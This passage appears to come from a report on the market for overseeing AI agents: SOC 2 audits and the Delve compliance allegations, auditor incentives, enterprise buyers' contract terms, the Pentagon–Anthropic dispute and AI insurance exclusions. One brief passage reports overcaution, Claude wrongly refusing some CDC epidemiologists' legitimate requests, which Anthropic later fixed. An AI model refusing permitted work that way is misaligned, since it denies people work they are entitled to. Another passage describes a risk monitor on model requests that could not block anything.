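2. They choose from the AICPA's five criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, according to BreachLock's *SOC 2 Penetration Testing*.
3. They list the controls that are supposed to meet those criteria. Amazon listed 92.
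4. The vendor hires and pays an accounting firm to test the controls. The firm must not have designed or operated any of them.
5. The firm writes a report with its opinion, the controls, its tests and their results, and the vendor shows it to the shops.

A Type I report covers how a vendor's controls were designed on a single date. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Type II is much more useful to a customer, because a vendor can switch off a control the day after a Type I audit.

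The tests can be quite thorough. In one audit that Schoenfeld describes, the auditor interviewed managers about remote logins, inspected the settings, and watched an engineer try to get into a machine without permission. But these tests concern access to data, and they provide little evidence about whether the agent pays the right refunds unless the vendor included the refund software in the audit and listed a relevant control. A vendor could leave that software out and still show shops a favourable report on its customer database.

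A SOC 2 report states what it covers, so a careful reader would notice what it leaves out. But many people say "SOC 2 certified" as if there were a pass mark. *The Assurance Gap*, from HITRUST, which sells a rival certification, points out that SOC 2 reports have no standard score, making it hard to compare many vendors. A company with thirty suppliers may just check that each one has a report.

The vendor therefore chooses the scope, the controls and the auditor, and pays for the audit. The shop only reads the report, though it bears the loss if the report is wrong.

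### How buyers made it a condition of sale

Before 2011, accountants used a standard called SAS 70 to report on clients' controls over customers' data, and clients advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified". SAS 70 was unsuited to this, and the AICPA created the SOC reports to end the confusion. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, SOC 2 covers the five broader criteria, and SOC 3 is a version of SOC 2 for readers who don't need all the evidence. The AICPA revised the system substantially in 2017.

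No general law requires any of these audits. Vendors buy them because some customers won't hand over data without one, and others need one for their own financial audits. If a customer keeps its sales records on a vendor's servers, the customer's auditor may refuse to approve its accounts without evidence that those servers are reliable. The law therefore creates some of the demand indirectly, by requiring public companies to have their accounts audited. A law requiring shops to supervise their AI agents could create demand for audits of agent vendors in the same way, even if it never mentioned vendors.

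*Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024) measured how common SOC audits were among S&P 500 companies in mid-2019. Nobody collects the reports centrally, so Schoenfeld looked for one on each company's website and, if there wasn't one, asked the company. Every company contacted replied, and 146 of the S&P 500 companies, or 29%, had SOC audits.

The share was 62% among information technology companies and 48% among financial ones, but only 8% among materials producers. Companies whose annual reports used terms such as "big data" and "cloud platform" the most were more likely to have an audit, even after controlling for industry. After similar adjustments, companies with SOC audits paid about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees than those without. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid $6.2 million for its SOC audits in 2018.

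This fits the idea that customers drive the demand, since a mining company holds little of its customers' data. But the study covers a single period and doesn't track sales, so it can't show that a company won contracts because of its audit. Some companies wouldn't say which kind of SOC audit they had, so the results mix SOC 1 with SOC 2. The companies studied are also among the largest in the world, and a start-up that sells agents may buy an audit for quite different reasons.

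In a summary of the paper, Schoenfeld reasons that if managers choose rationally, the audits must be worth at least what they cost. This is true for each company but not necessarily for all of them together, as with the entry requirement in the two-vendor game. The 146 companies paid a total of about $131 million a year for SOC audits, and some of that may have only kept them from losing customers to each other.

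Smaller companies now face the same demand. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), written under a pseudonym by a self-described customer of the compliance start-up Delve, reports that large buyers expect practically every technology supplier to have had a SOC 2 audit within the past year. In *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026), the compliance software company Scytale advertises to start-ups with the message that a prospective customer has just asked for a SOC 2 report they don't have. Scytale has an interest in that message, but both accounts are about losing a sale for lack of a report, and neither mentions charging more because of one. This is consistent with SOC 2 being an entry requirement, although two such accounts can't establish that.

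### Whether audited companies have fewer breaches

There is very little evidence on whether a SOC 2 audit makes a data breach less likely. A simple comparison of companies with and without reports wouldn't settle the question. Companies that hold a lot of customer data are more likely to buy an audit and also more attractive to hackers, so audits could look useless even if they helped. Audits could also look effective only because careful companies buy them.

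The nearest good evidence concerns ordinary financial audits, which include some testing of computer systems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies, inspected different audit firms for the first time in different years. Liu (2020) used this difference in timing in *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?* and found that after a firm was inspected, its clients were less likely to have a data breach than the clients of firms not yet inspected. Liu also found that after an audit firm had a failure with one client, its other clients had fewer breaches, presumably because the firm tightened its tests.

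The published version, *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025), looks more narrowly at inspections that found faults in how auditors tested computer controls. Clients whose auditors improved this testing were again significantly less likely to have a breach.

So better auditing can make data safer. But the improvement in Liu's study came after a public body inspected the auditors, and that body doesn't inspect SOC 2 audits. For those, the AICPA relies on peer review, in which accountants examine other firms' work. Liu's result therefore supports inspecting SOC 2 auditors more than it supports trusting their current reports.

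### What automation did to price and speed

Preparing for a SOC 2 audit used to take months of spreadsheets and screenshots. Vanta, Drata and other companies now sell software that connects to a client's cloud accounts, collects evidence, supplies standard policies and passes everything to an auditor. Thoropass also employs the auditors, and its customers report finishing up to 60% faster, according to YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile. Delve's sales staff promised DeepDelver's employer that SOC 2 would take 10 hours of work instead of hundreds.

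Delve offered that employer a price of $15,000, then $13,000. When the employer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Schoenfeld assumes that SOC auditors charge about $300 an hour. At that rate, $6,000 would pay for at most 20 hours of auditing, if none of it went on the software, the second certification or the penetration test. A start-up needs far less auditing than Alphabet, and some audit firms charge much less than $300 an hour. This is one customer's account of one negotiation, but if other prices are similar, auditors have little time to look for problems.

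An audit can get cheaper without getting worse. Software that copies login records straight from a client's systems saves work only for companies that control their logins, so the report becomes cheaper for careful companies and remains a useful signal. But if the software supplies documents that a company can sign without doing what they describe, the report becomes cheap for careless companies too, and buyers learn nothing from it.

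### Who gained the lasting advantage

Companies that sell compliance software have done well. In *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, written for the research firm Sacra, Asplund (2026) estimates that Vanta's subscriptions were worth $300 million a year in April 2026, up from about $40 million in July 2022. The estimate for Drata is $98 million in January 2025. Vanta's growth rate implies about $178 million in April 2025, so it was probably almost twice Drata's size in early 2025. These are an outsider's estimates, and they include products other than SOC 2.

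The whole market was growing, so Vanta's fast growth doesn't prove that it has a moat. Customers have some reason to stay, since they need a new report every year and have already connected their systems to the software. But competition for new customers seems fierce, because Delve cut its price by more than half when a customer mentioned a rival.

Accountants have a more secure position. Only a licensed accounting firm may issue a SOC report, so a software company can't do without them, however good its product is. This rule protects the profession but not individual firms, which can easily lose clients to cheaper competitors.

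The companies that buy the reports have the weakest claim to a lasting advantage, because any rival can buy one too, perhaps for a few thousand dollars. A start-up that gets its report a year before its competitors may win some contracts in that year. After that, the report only allows it to compete.

Asplund expects the pattern to repeat with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as certified companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic press their suppliers to get certified. Asplund based this forecast partly on the EU's AI Act taking full effect in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Customer pressure could still be enough to spread certification, as it was for SOC 2. If so, certifying early would probably give an agent vendor only a temporary advantage.

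### The Delve affair

Delve was one of the fastest-growing sellers of compliance software. It was founded in 2023 and reached a $300 million valuation with backing from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. In March 2026, DeepDelver accused it of selling fake compliance.

The central allegation, according to Analytics Drift, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports produced through Delve were nearly identical, down to their grammatical errors. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, that the audit firms approved them without proper checks, and that clients could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. The reports came to light through a spreadsheet that, by this account, Delve had left open to the public.

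Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. It says the company supplies only software and draft reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final versions. It attributes the similarities to standard sets of controls, which other compliance companies also use, and describes the board minutes as templates for clients to edit.

The defence about standard controls is partly reasonable, because honest reports on two small companies that use the same cloud provider could share most of their wording. But they should differ in the details of the tests, such as which employees' accounts the auditor sampled, when, and which of them had a problem. Standard controls wouldn't explain hundreds of reports in which those details were identical or missing. Without comparing those details, we can't tell from the count of 493 whether the defence holds.

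In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the company apologised to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that it had grown too fast to meet its own standards. It offered all active customers free new audits and penetration tests, removed some audit firms from its network, and stopped any automation that touched the auditors' work. It also claimed that an attacker had bought its product under false pretences, stolen its data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the original audits were sound. The results of the new audits would be better evidence, especially if auditors with no earlier connection to Delve carried them out.

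Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Hills reports in Villpress that the accelerator's chief executive said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. The Tech reports that one of Delve's founders called it "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes how several well-known clients announced moves to rival platforms, and Asplund thinks the affair has helped established sellers such as Vanta. Reputation therefore had some effect, but only after somebody had compared hundreds of confidential reports.

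Corporate Compliance Insights says that the allegations are unproven, and no court is known to have ruled on them. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists Delve as a defendant in a federal lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Being named in the lawsuit doesn't establish that Delve did anything wrong or that its work was connected to the breach.

Delve's clients may be harmed regardless of what the courts decide. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. If a shop's agent vendor had shown it one of the reports, the shop could be in that position without having heard of Delve. It would have had little chance of noticing a problem, since it couldn't tell from one report that hundreds of others shared its wording.

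### When the audited company pays the auditor

Whatever happened at Delve, SOC 2 gives auditors an incentive to go easy on clients. A company usually buys the audit because a sale depends on it. An auditor who finds serious faults delays that sale and may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Missing the faults does the auditor much less harm since, as Schoenfeld notes, clients' customers typically can't hold audit firms liable for breaches.

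Large accounting firms have a strong reason to be careful, because a scandal over one SOC audit could drive away other clients. A small firm that gets most of its work through one software platform has less reason to be careful. Few readers of its reports know its name, and the platform, which wants its customers to pass quickly, can send the work to another firm.

In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an AICPA vice president warns that some firms rely too heavily on such platforms and don't use enough of their own judgment. The AICPA's peer reviewers are now watching firms that produce many reports this way. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that buyers will treat the reports as a commodity, or worse, if the AICPA doesn't police them. Closer review should catch some bad audits, but the client would still choose the auditor and pay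 the fee.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when that changes. The state required certain polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. Working with the state's regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years:

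1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory couldn't reward a good result.
3. Other engineers went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference was in their incentives, not their skill.

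The factories under the new system also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread among factories, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. SOC 2 lacks this kind of evidence, which covers the harm itself as well as the paperwork.

The researchers introduced several changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Back-checks alone might have produced most of the benefit. The regulator could also punish factories that broke the limits, so a factory that expected an honest report had a reason to clean up. An honest audit of an AI agent would have less effect if nobody acted on a bad result.

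### What this means for audits of agents

Someone would need the power to take the choice of auditor away from the agent vendor. In Gujarat, the state already required the audits. If audits of agents remain voluntary, a group of large buyers could agree to accept reports only from auditors assigned at random, or the AICPA could make random assignment a condition of using its name. A single buyer couldn't do this, because a vendor with hundreds of other customers could refuse.

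Back-checks needn't cost much. Suppose an audit of a refund agent costs $20,000, and a second team repeats one audit in five at the same price. This adds an average of $4,000 per audit, or 20%. If an auditor could save $10,000 by skipping the tests, and a back-check would always reveal it, a penalty of more than $50,000 would make cheating unprofitable on average. For a firm that gets regular work from the central fund, losing that work might be a large enough penalty.

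Back-checks are harder for agents than for chimneys, though, because an agent's behaviour varies and the vendor may have changed the model between the two visits. If the auditor finds 2 wrong refunds in 1,000 and the second team finds 5, the difference could easily be chance, and both could have done honest work. If the second team finds 20, the auditor would need to explain the difference. The vendor would also have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested.

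Random assignment also doesn't stop vendors from narrowing the scope of an audit. Even an honest auditor the vendor can't influence will miss the bad refunds if the vendor leaves the refund tool out of the audit. Buyers, or whoever runs the central fund, would have to set a minimum scope that includes the agent's tools, its permissions and the data it can reach. The fund could also keep every report, which would make it easy to spot hundreds that share the same text.

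The AICPA is piloting a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind the AIUC-1 standard. The full launch is expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy. A pilot is a good time to try random assignment and back-checks on some audits, since few vendors and auditors have yet built businesses that depend on choosing each other.

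## What enterprise buyers ask for and pay for

A SOC 2 report gets a vendor past only one step of a sale to a large company. Several people with different aims control the other steps, and an oversight layer that pleases one may annoy another.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a retail chain is considering a refund agent that costs $300,000 a year. The head of customer service is the business sponsor, meaning she wants the agent and will pay for it from her budget.

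| Step | Who decides | What oversight can do to the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing candidates | Business sponsor | Lose it, if the agent looks slow beside its rivals |
| Security questionnaire | Security team | Lose it if controls are missing, or speed it up if the answers are ready |
| Legal review | Lawyers | Delay it while they work out who pays for mistakes |
| Contract | Lawyers and purchasing staff | Win it, if good controls let the vendor accept more liability |
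| Pilot | Sponsor and security team | Win it by catching errors, or lose it through false alarms |
| Renewal | Sponsor and finance department | Win it, if the logs show that the agent saved money |

Buyers' questionnaires tend to cover what is easy to check. In Barry's *Enterprises Are Handing Over Authority and Calling It a Software Purchase*, the head of the agent vendor Cleric sets a minimum of a SOC 2 Type II report, a public security page and independently verified penetration tests. Every serious candidate can meet these requirements, so they rule out some vendors but don't help the buyer choose among the rest. Ryoji Morii, a governance consultant, tells Barry that most buyers check certificates and contractual protections but don't look closely enough at the agent's access. He would ask which decisions the agent can make, when a person must approve them, and whether the buyer could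 later reconstruct who authorised what. Two vendors with identical certificates might answer very differently, so asking these questions gives the better one a chance to win.

Cleric's agent can read a customer's systems but can't change them. Its chief executive says this limits the damage to zero even in the worst case, but an agent that can read customer records can also leak them. Read-only access also wouldn't work for an agent that issues refunds. Still, a security team can confirm this limit quickly, so it may be easier to sell than a monitoring system whose quality is hard to judge.

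In the pilot, the sponsor sees what oversight costs. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests and holds 500 of them for a clerk, who finds 20 wrong refunds averaging $100. At $4 per review, the reviews cost $2,000 and save $2,000, and 480 customers are delayed unnecessarily. A rival agent holds only 100 requests and catches 15 of the errors, so its reviews cost $400 and save $1,500. The retailer would be right to prefer the rival even though it catches fewer errors, because it saves $1,100 after review costs and delays fewer customers.

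By the time the contract is up for renewal, the agent holds digital keys to the retailer's order, payment and email systems. According to Chris Camacho of the security company Abstract, most organisations that end a contract wrongly believe they have cancelled all of the vendor's keys. A vendor that keeps a complete list of its keys makes its agent safer but also easier to replace.

### Contract terms that decide who pays

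Barry points out that after a serious failure the vendor loses a contract, while the buyer loses data, faces regulators and spends months finding out what happened. Four contract terms can change this imbalance.

A liability cap is the most a vendor must pay a buyer. Suppose a retailer pays $300,000 a year for an agent and the cap equals one year's fees. If a leak costs the retailer $5 million, the vendor pays $300,000 and the retailer bears the other 94%. The retailer could ask for a $3 million cap instead. If a careless vendor's agent has a 2% chance of such a leak each year, the higher cap adds $54,000 to that vendor's expected annual costs. It adds only $27,000 for a vendor whose oversight halves the risk. The higher cap then works like Akerlof's guarantee, provided the vendor could pay $3 million.

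An indemnity is the vendor's promise to cover claims that other people bring against the buyer, and it is the term that matters most to people outside the contract. If a gift's recipient sues the retailer over a leaked address, the vendor pays, which gives it a reason to prevent leaks. But the vendor pays only for claims that victims bring, and the indemnity is worth much less if those payments count towards the liability cap.

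Audit rights let the buyer inspect the vendor's controls or send in a tester. The buyer can use them to check what a SOC 2 report doesn't cover, such as a refund tool that the vendor left out of the audit, but they have little value if the buyer never uses them.

The retailer often needs logs to enforce the other terms. To claim under the indemnity or up to the cap, it has to show that the vendor's agent caused the loss. If the vendor deletes its logs after 90 days and the leak comes to light after eight months, the retailer may have no proof. The contract should specify what the agent records, who holds the records and for how long. A vendor with poor controls has a reason to resist these terms, since good logs would be evidence against it.

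### What buyers say

Sinch (2026), which sells messaging and voice services to businesses, reports that 74% of enterprises have rolled back or shut down an AI agent after deploying it. The survey covered 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries, all at director level or above in organisations with at least 1,000 employees (Sinch, *About “The AI Production Paradox” research*, 2026). The questions were only about agents that communicate with customers, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds, such as coding agents.

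The 74% covers rollbacks for any reason. CX Dive reports that nearly a third of organisations named customer data exposure as the leading cause, 22% named hallucination (made-up answers) or brand risk, and 16% couldn't diagnose what had gone wrong. If these are shares of the companies that had a rollback, the three groups make up about half of all respondents.

Among organisations with mature governance, the share with a rollback was even higher, at 81%. These companies may run more agents, notice more faults and find it easier to switch an agent off. One or two extra agents could explain the whole difference. If each agent has a 20% chance of a rollback, a company with six agents has a 74% chance of at least one, and a company with seven or eight has a chance of about 80%. Governance could therefore be helping even though these companies are more likely to have had a rollback. Sinch's chief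 product officer argues otherwise in *Early findings from 2,500+ enterprise leaders*, saying that if governance were the answer, the most mature teams would roll back less.

Rollback rates also vary a lot by region. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) puts the rate at 63% in North America and 90% in France. Companies in these places may really differ that much, or they may define a rollback differently, since the term could cover anything from pausing an agent for an afternoon to abandoning it for good.

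Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. Only 21% said they had mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on what an agent can decide, real-time monitoring and full records of its actions. But 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027, so at least 53% expected to do so but did not have mature governance when surveyed. Deloitte, which sells advice on governance, concludes that putting safety first is likely to be the faster and cheaper route. It also reports that companies succeeding with agents build up governance and start with low-risk uses. This could be because governance helps, or because successful companies have more money to spend on it.

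### What buyers do

Barry cites an EY poll in which 85% of technology leaders put speed to market and rapid improvement first, and only 15% insisted on full testing before launch. More than half of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. In a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, 14% of agents went live with full approval from security and IT, though some of the others may have had partial approval.

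These are still survey answers, and the sponsors benefit from alarming results. But respondents have less reason to invent a failing than to exaggerate a strength, so these answers are probably more reliable than claims of mature governance. They also fit Camacho's description of a typical purchase, in which a manager brings in a tool to save time and the security team finds out after the agent has access.

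When this happens, the purchase never goes through the steps at which oversight could win the sale. In the two-vendor game, a vendor should invest in oversight that costs 10 and saves the buyer 12, provided no sales move to or from a rival. But suppose the sponsor's own budget saves only 4 of the 12, and the rest of the savings go to the IT and legal departments. If she buys without involving them, the vendor can charge only 4 more, so it doesn't invest. Letting managers skip the review therefore changes what vendors offer as well as what the company buys.

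Strict controls can also tempt staff to go around them. In the EY poll, 45% of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year through employees' unauthorised use of outside AI tools. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official as saying that 20 minutes at home with a personal AI subscription produces as much work as four hours on government systems. The official can't build agents on the government's AI platform or connect it to an inbox. Nothing suggests that this official took government work home, but a difference that large would tempt many people to do so.

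There is less evidence about what buyers spend. Sinch reports that 75% of enterprises invest in trust, security and compliance, compared with 63% that invest in AI development. These figures count companies, not dollars, so a company that spends $10,000 on compliance counts as much as one that spends $10 million. Sinch also reports that 84% of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure. For a team of ten that costs $2 million a year, that is at least $1 million in wages. This suggests that buyers do pay for oversight, but much of the money goes to their own engineers. A vendor could win business by replacing some of that work, which is also Sinch's sales pitch.

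None of these figures is a price premium, but a vendor may still profit from oversight without charging more, by shortening the governance delays that the IBM survey found. If the refund agent saves the retailer $100,000 a month, controls and documents that shorten the review by two months are worth an extra $200,000 to the retailer in the first year, or two-thirds of the agent's annual price. The vendor keeps this advantage only until rivals can answer the review's questions as quickly.

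### What the US government requires

Private buyers negotiate terms one contract at a time, whereas the US government can write its terms into purchasing rules. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schemes for federal agencies, published a draft clause on AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause covered where the AI came from, how the vendor could use government data, changes to the system and its performance, and it would have overridden the vendor's commercial terms.

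Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a revised draft from June that was much easier on vendors. GSA dropped a proposed licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and capped the vendor's liability for the cost of removing its system. Vendors would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government could end a contract for cause, and they would no longer have to reveal trade secrets in their documentation.

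Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the vendors that still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the clause's "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA issued the clause on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. It included some of the changes industry groups had requested and applied from 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

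Vendors need safeguards for government data to sell to agencies at all. The licence for any lawful purpose would instead have stopped vendors from setting their own limits on how agencies used the vendors' AI. Such limits were the subject of a much larger dispute at the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been a demanding but satisfied customer of Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The department and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, before approving it for use. Anthropic didn't run or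 supervise those tests.

Anthropic's terms for the department banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were only contractual promises, not an oversight layer. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans. The version for national security users did have a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

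In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans, arguing among other things that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic refused.

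In response, the government did more than change suppliers. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and the department then designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

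Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $2 billion loss would be 20 times the average annual value of the $200 million agreement. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over the losses. A preliminary injunction in March limited the immediate effects. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business.

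The courts disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. In August the California court struck down the designation made under one law, along with the wider bans, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. It noted that the department had not treated the restrictions as a security risk during the two years they had been in place. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its views on regulation.

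If the D.C. Circuit is right, this is a clear case of a buyer penalising a restriction. If the California court is right, the restriction still led to the breakdown with the Pentagon, but Anthropic suffered the wider penalties because it argued its case in public. In that case, a vendor that kept similar limits quietly might lose only the one customer. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

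Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation. In the two-vendor game, s for a vendor with this kind of restriction would then include lost sales to other customers as well as the lost Pentagon contract. Few vendors would accept those losses for a clause they can't enforce.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other vendors, roughly six months after the department ordered Anthropic's products removed. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI platform in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

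The Pentagon objected to a limit that the vendor controlled, not to oversight in general, since it tests models itself. A retailer might likewise welcome a refund cap that it could set at $200 or $500, but object to a contract that forbade refunds over $200.

Some evidence suggests the department also wanted fewer safeguards inside the model. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the department sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A low refusal rate can mean weak safeguards, but it can also mean fewer mistaken refusals, which a buyer can reasonably want. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose epidemiologists need to discuss diseases, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

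### Which buyers pay for oversight

Oversight is most likely to help a vendor win contracts with buyers that would bear a large loss themselves and employ people who can judge the controls. The Pentagon was such a buyer before the dispute. Passing its vetting gave Anthropic a very strong position, and Michael later said the department had been mistaken to rely on a single model. The position was not a lasting moat, because Anthropic lost it within months once the Pentagon wanted alternatives. A bank buying an agent that makes payments has similar reasons to examine the controls closely, though it is less likely to punish a vendor it rejects.

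A manager who buys alone, for a task where mistakes do little harm or harm someone else, has reason to treat oversight as a formality. She needs a certificate to show if anyone asks, and the cheapest one will do. Vendors that sell mainly to such managers have little reason to build anything the certificate doesn't cover.

Many large companies contain both kinds of buyer. A retailer might accept a certificate for an agent that drafts replies to customers but spend three months testing one that can issue refunds. Its security team can make more purchases subject to review by controlling which systems agents can access. If no agent can reach the payment system without the team's approval, a sponsor in a hurry has to choose a vendor that can pass the review.

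## What insurers exclude, require and reward

An insurer that covers an AI agent pays for some of the agent's mistakes, so it has a reason, which a manager buying the agent without an insurer may lack, to examine how the agent is overseen. The insurer can charge less for a safer agent, require certain controls as a condition of cover, or refuse to insure the agent.

| Tool | How it can change a vendor's care | What the insurer has to know |
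|---|---|---|
| Price | A safer agent costs less to insure | How likely this particular agent is to cause a loss |
| Conditions of cover | A vendor without the required controls gets no policy, or no payment after a loss | Which controls prevent losses, and whether the vendor keeps them running |
| Refusal | The vendor bears its own losses | Almost nothing |

Refusal needs the least information, which may be why many insurers tried it first.

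### What a lower premium can pay for

Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million loss that its policy would cover, and an oversight layer costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The insurer's expected loss would fall from $20,000 to $10,000 a year. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving as a lower premium, the layer would cost the vendor $90,000 a year more than it saved.

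Premiums are higher than expected losses because they also pay for the insurer's staff, capital and profit. According to Trout, insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. At 50%, the vendor would pay a $40,000 premium, and halving the risk could save it at most $20,000. With the same 2% risk, the discount would pay for the oversight only if the insured loss were at least $5 million.

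The rest has to come from customers. A retailer that pays $300,000 a year for a refund agent might accept only insured vendors. If insurers won't cover the vendor without the oversight layer, and the vendor makes $90,000 a year on the contract, winning that contract makes up for the missing $80,000. Meeting the insurer's condition is then worth much more to the vendor than the insurer's discount. But this works only if retailers ask for insurance, and once rivals meet the same condition, it becomes an entry requirement.

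Insurance can also make a vendor less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. The vendor would gain $10,000 a year from halving its risk if it were uninsured, but nothing if a policy covered all its losses at a price that ignored its controls. A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer does, restores some of the incentive. With a $200,000 deductible, halving the risk saves the vendor $2,000 a year. Insurers can also monitor their customers, advise them on safety, and refuse to pay if a customer broke the policy's terms.

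Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. They have the most potential to do so when firms take too little care even without insurance, as a vendor does if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause.

### The new exclusions

Many American insurers base their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims that they injured other people or damaged other people's property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of the exclusions.

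| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That includes the language model in a refund agent. If the agent tells a customer that her cracked kettle is safe and it scalds her, CG 40 47 could let the shop's insurer refuse the claim. A general liability policy wouldn't normally cover wrong refunds, even without the exclusion.

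None of the three forms makes an exception for careful firms, so a shop that had a clerk check every safety answer would lose the same cover as one that checked none. The insurer W. R. Berkley has an even broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Insurance Journal reports that this exclusion removes cover for claims about a company's AI policies and procedures, and for claims that the company failed to notice AI-generated content from somebody else.

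An exclusion can still encourage care, because a shop that must compensate the scalded customer with its own money saves that full amount by preventing the accident. But this works only if the shop knows about the exclusion and can pay. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. If the shop can't pay, the exclusion moves part of the loss to the customer.

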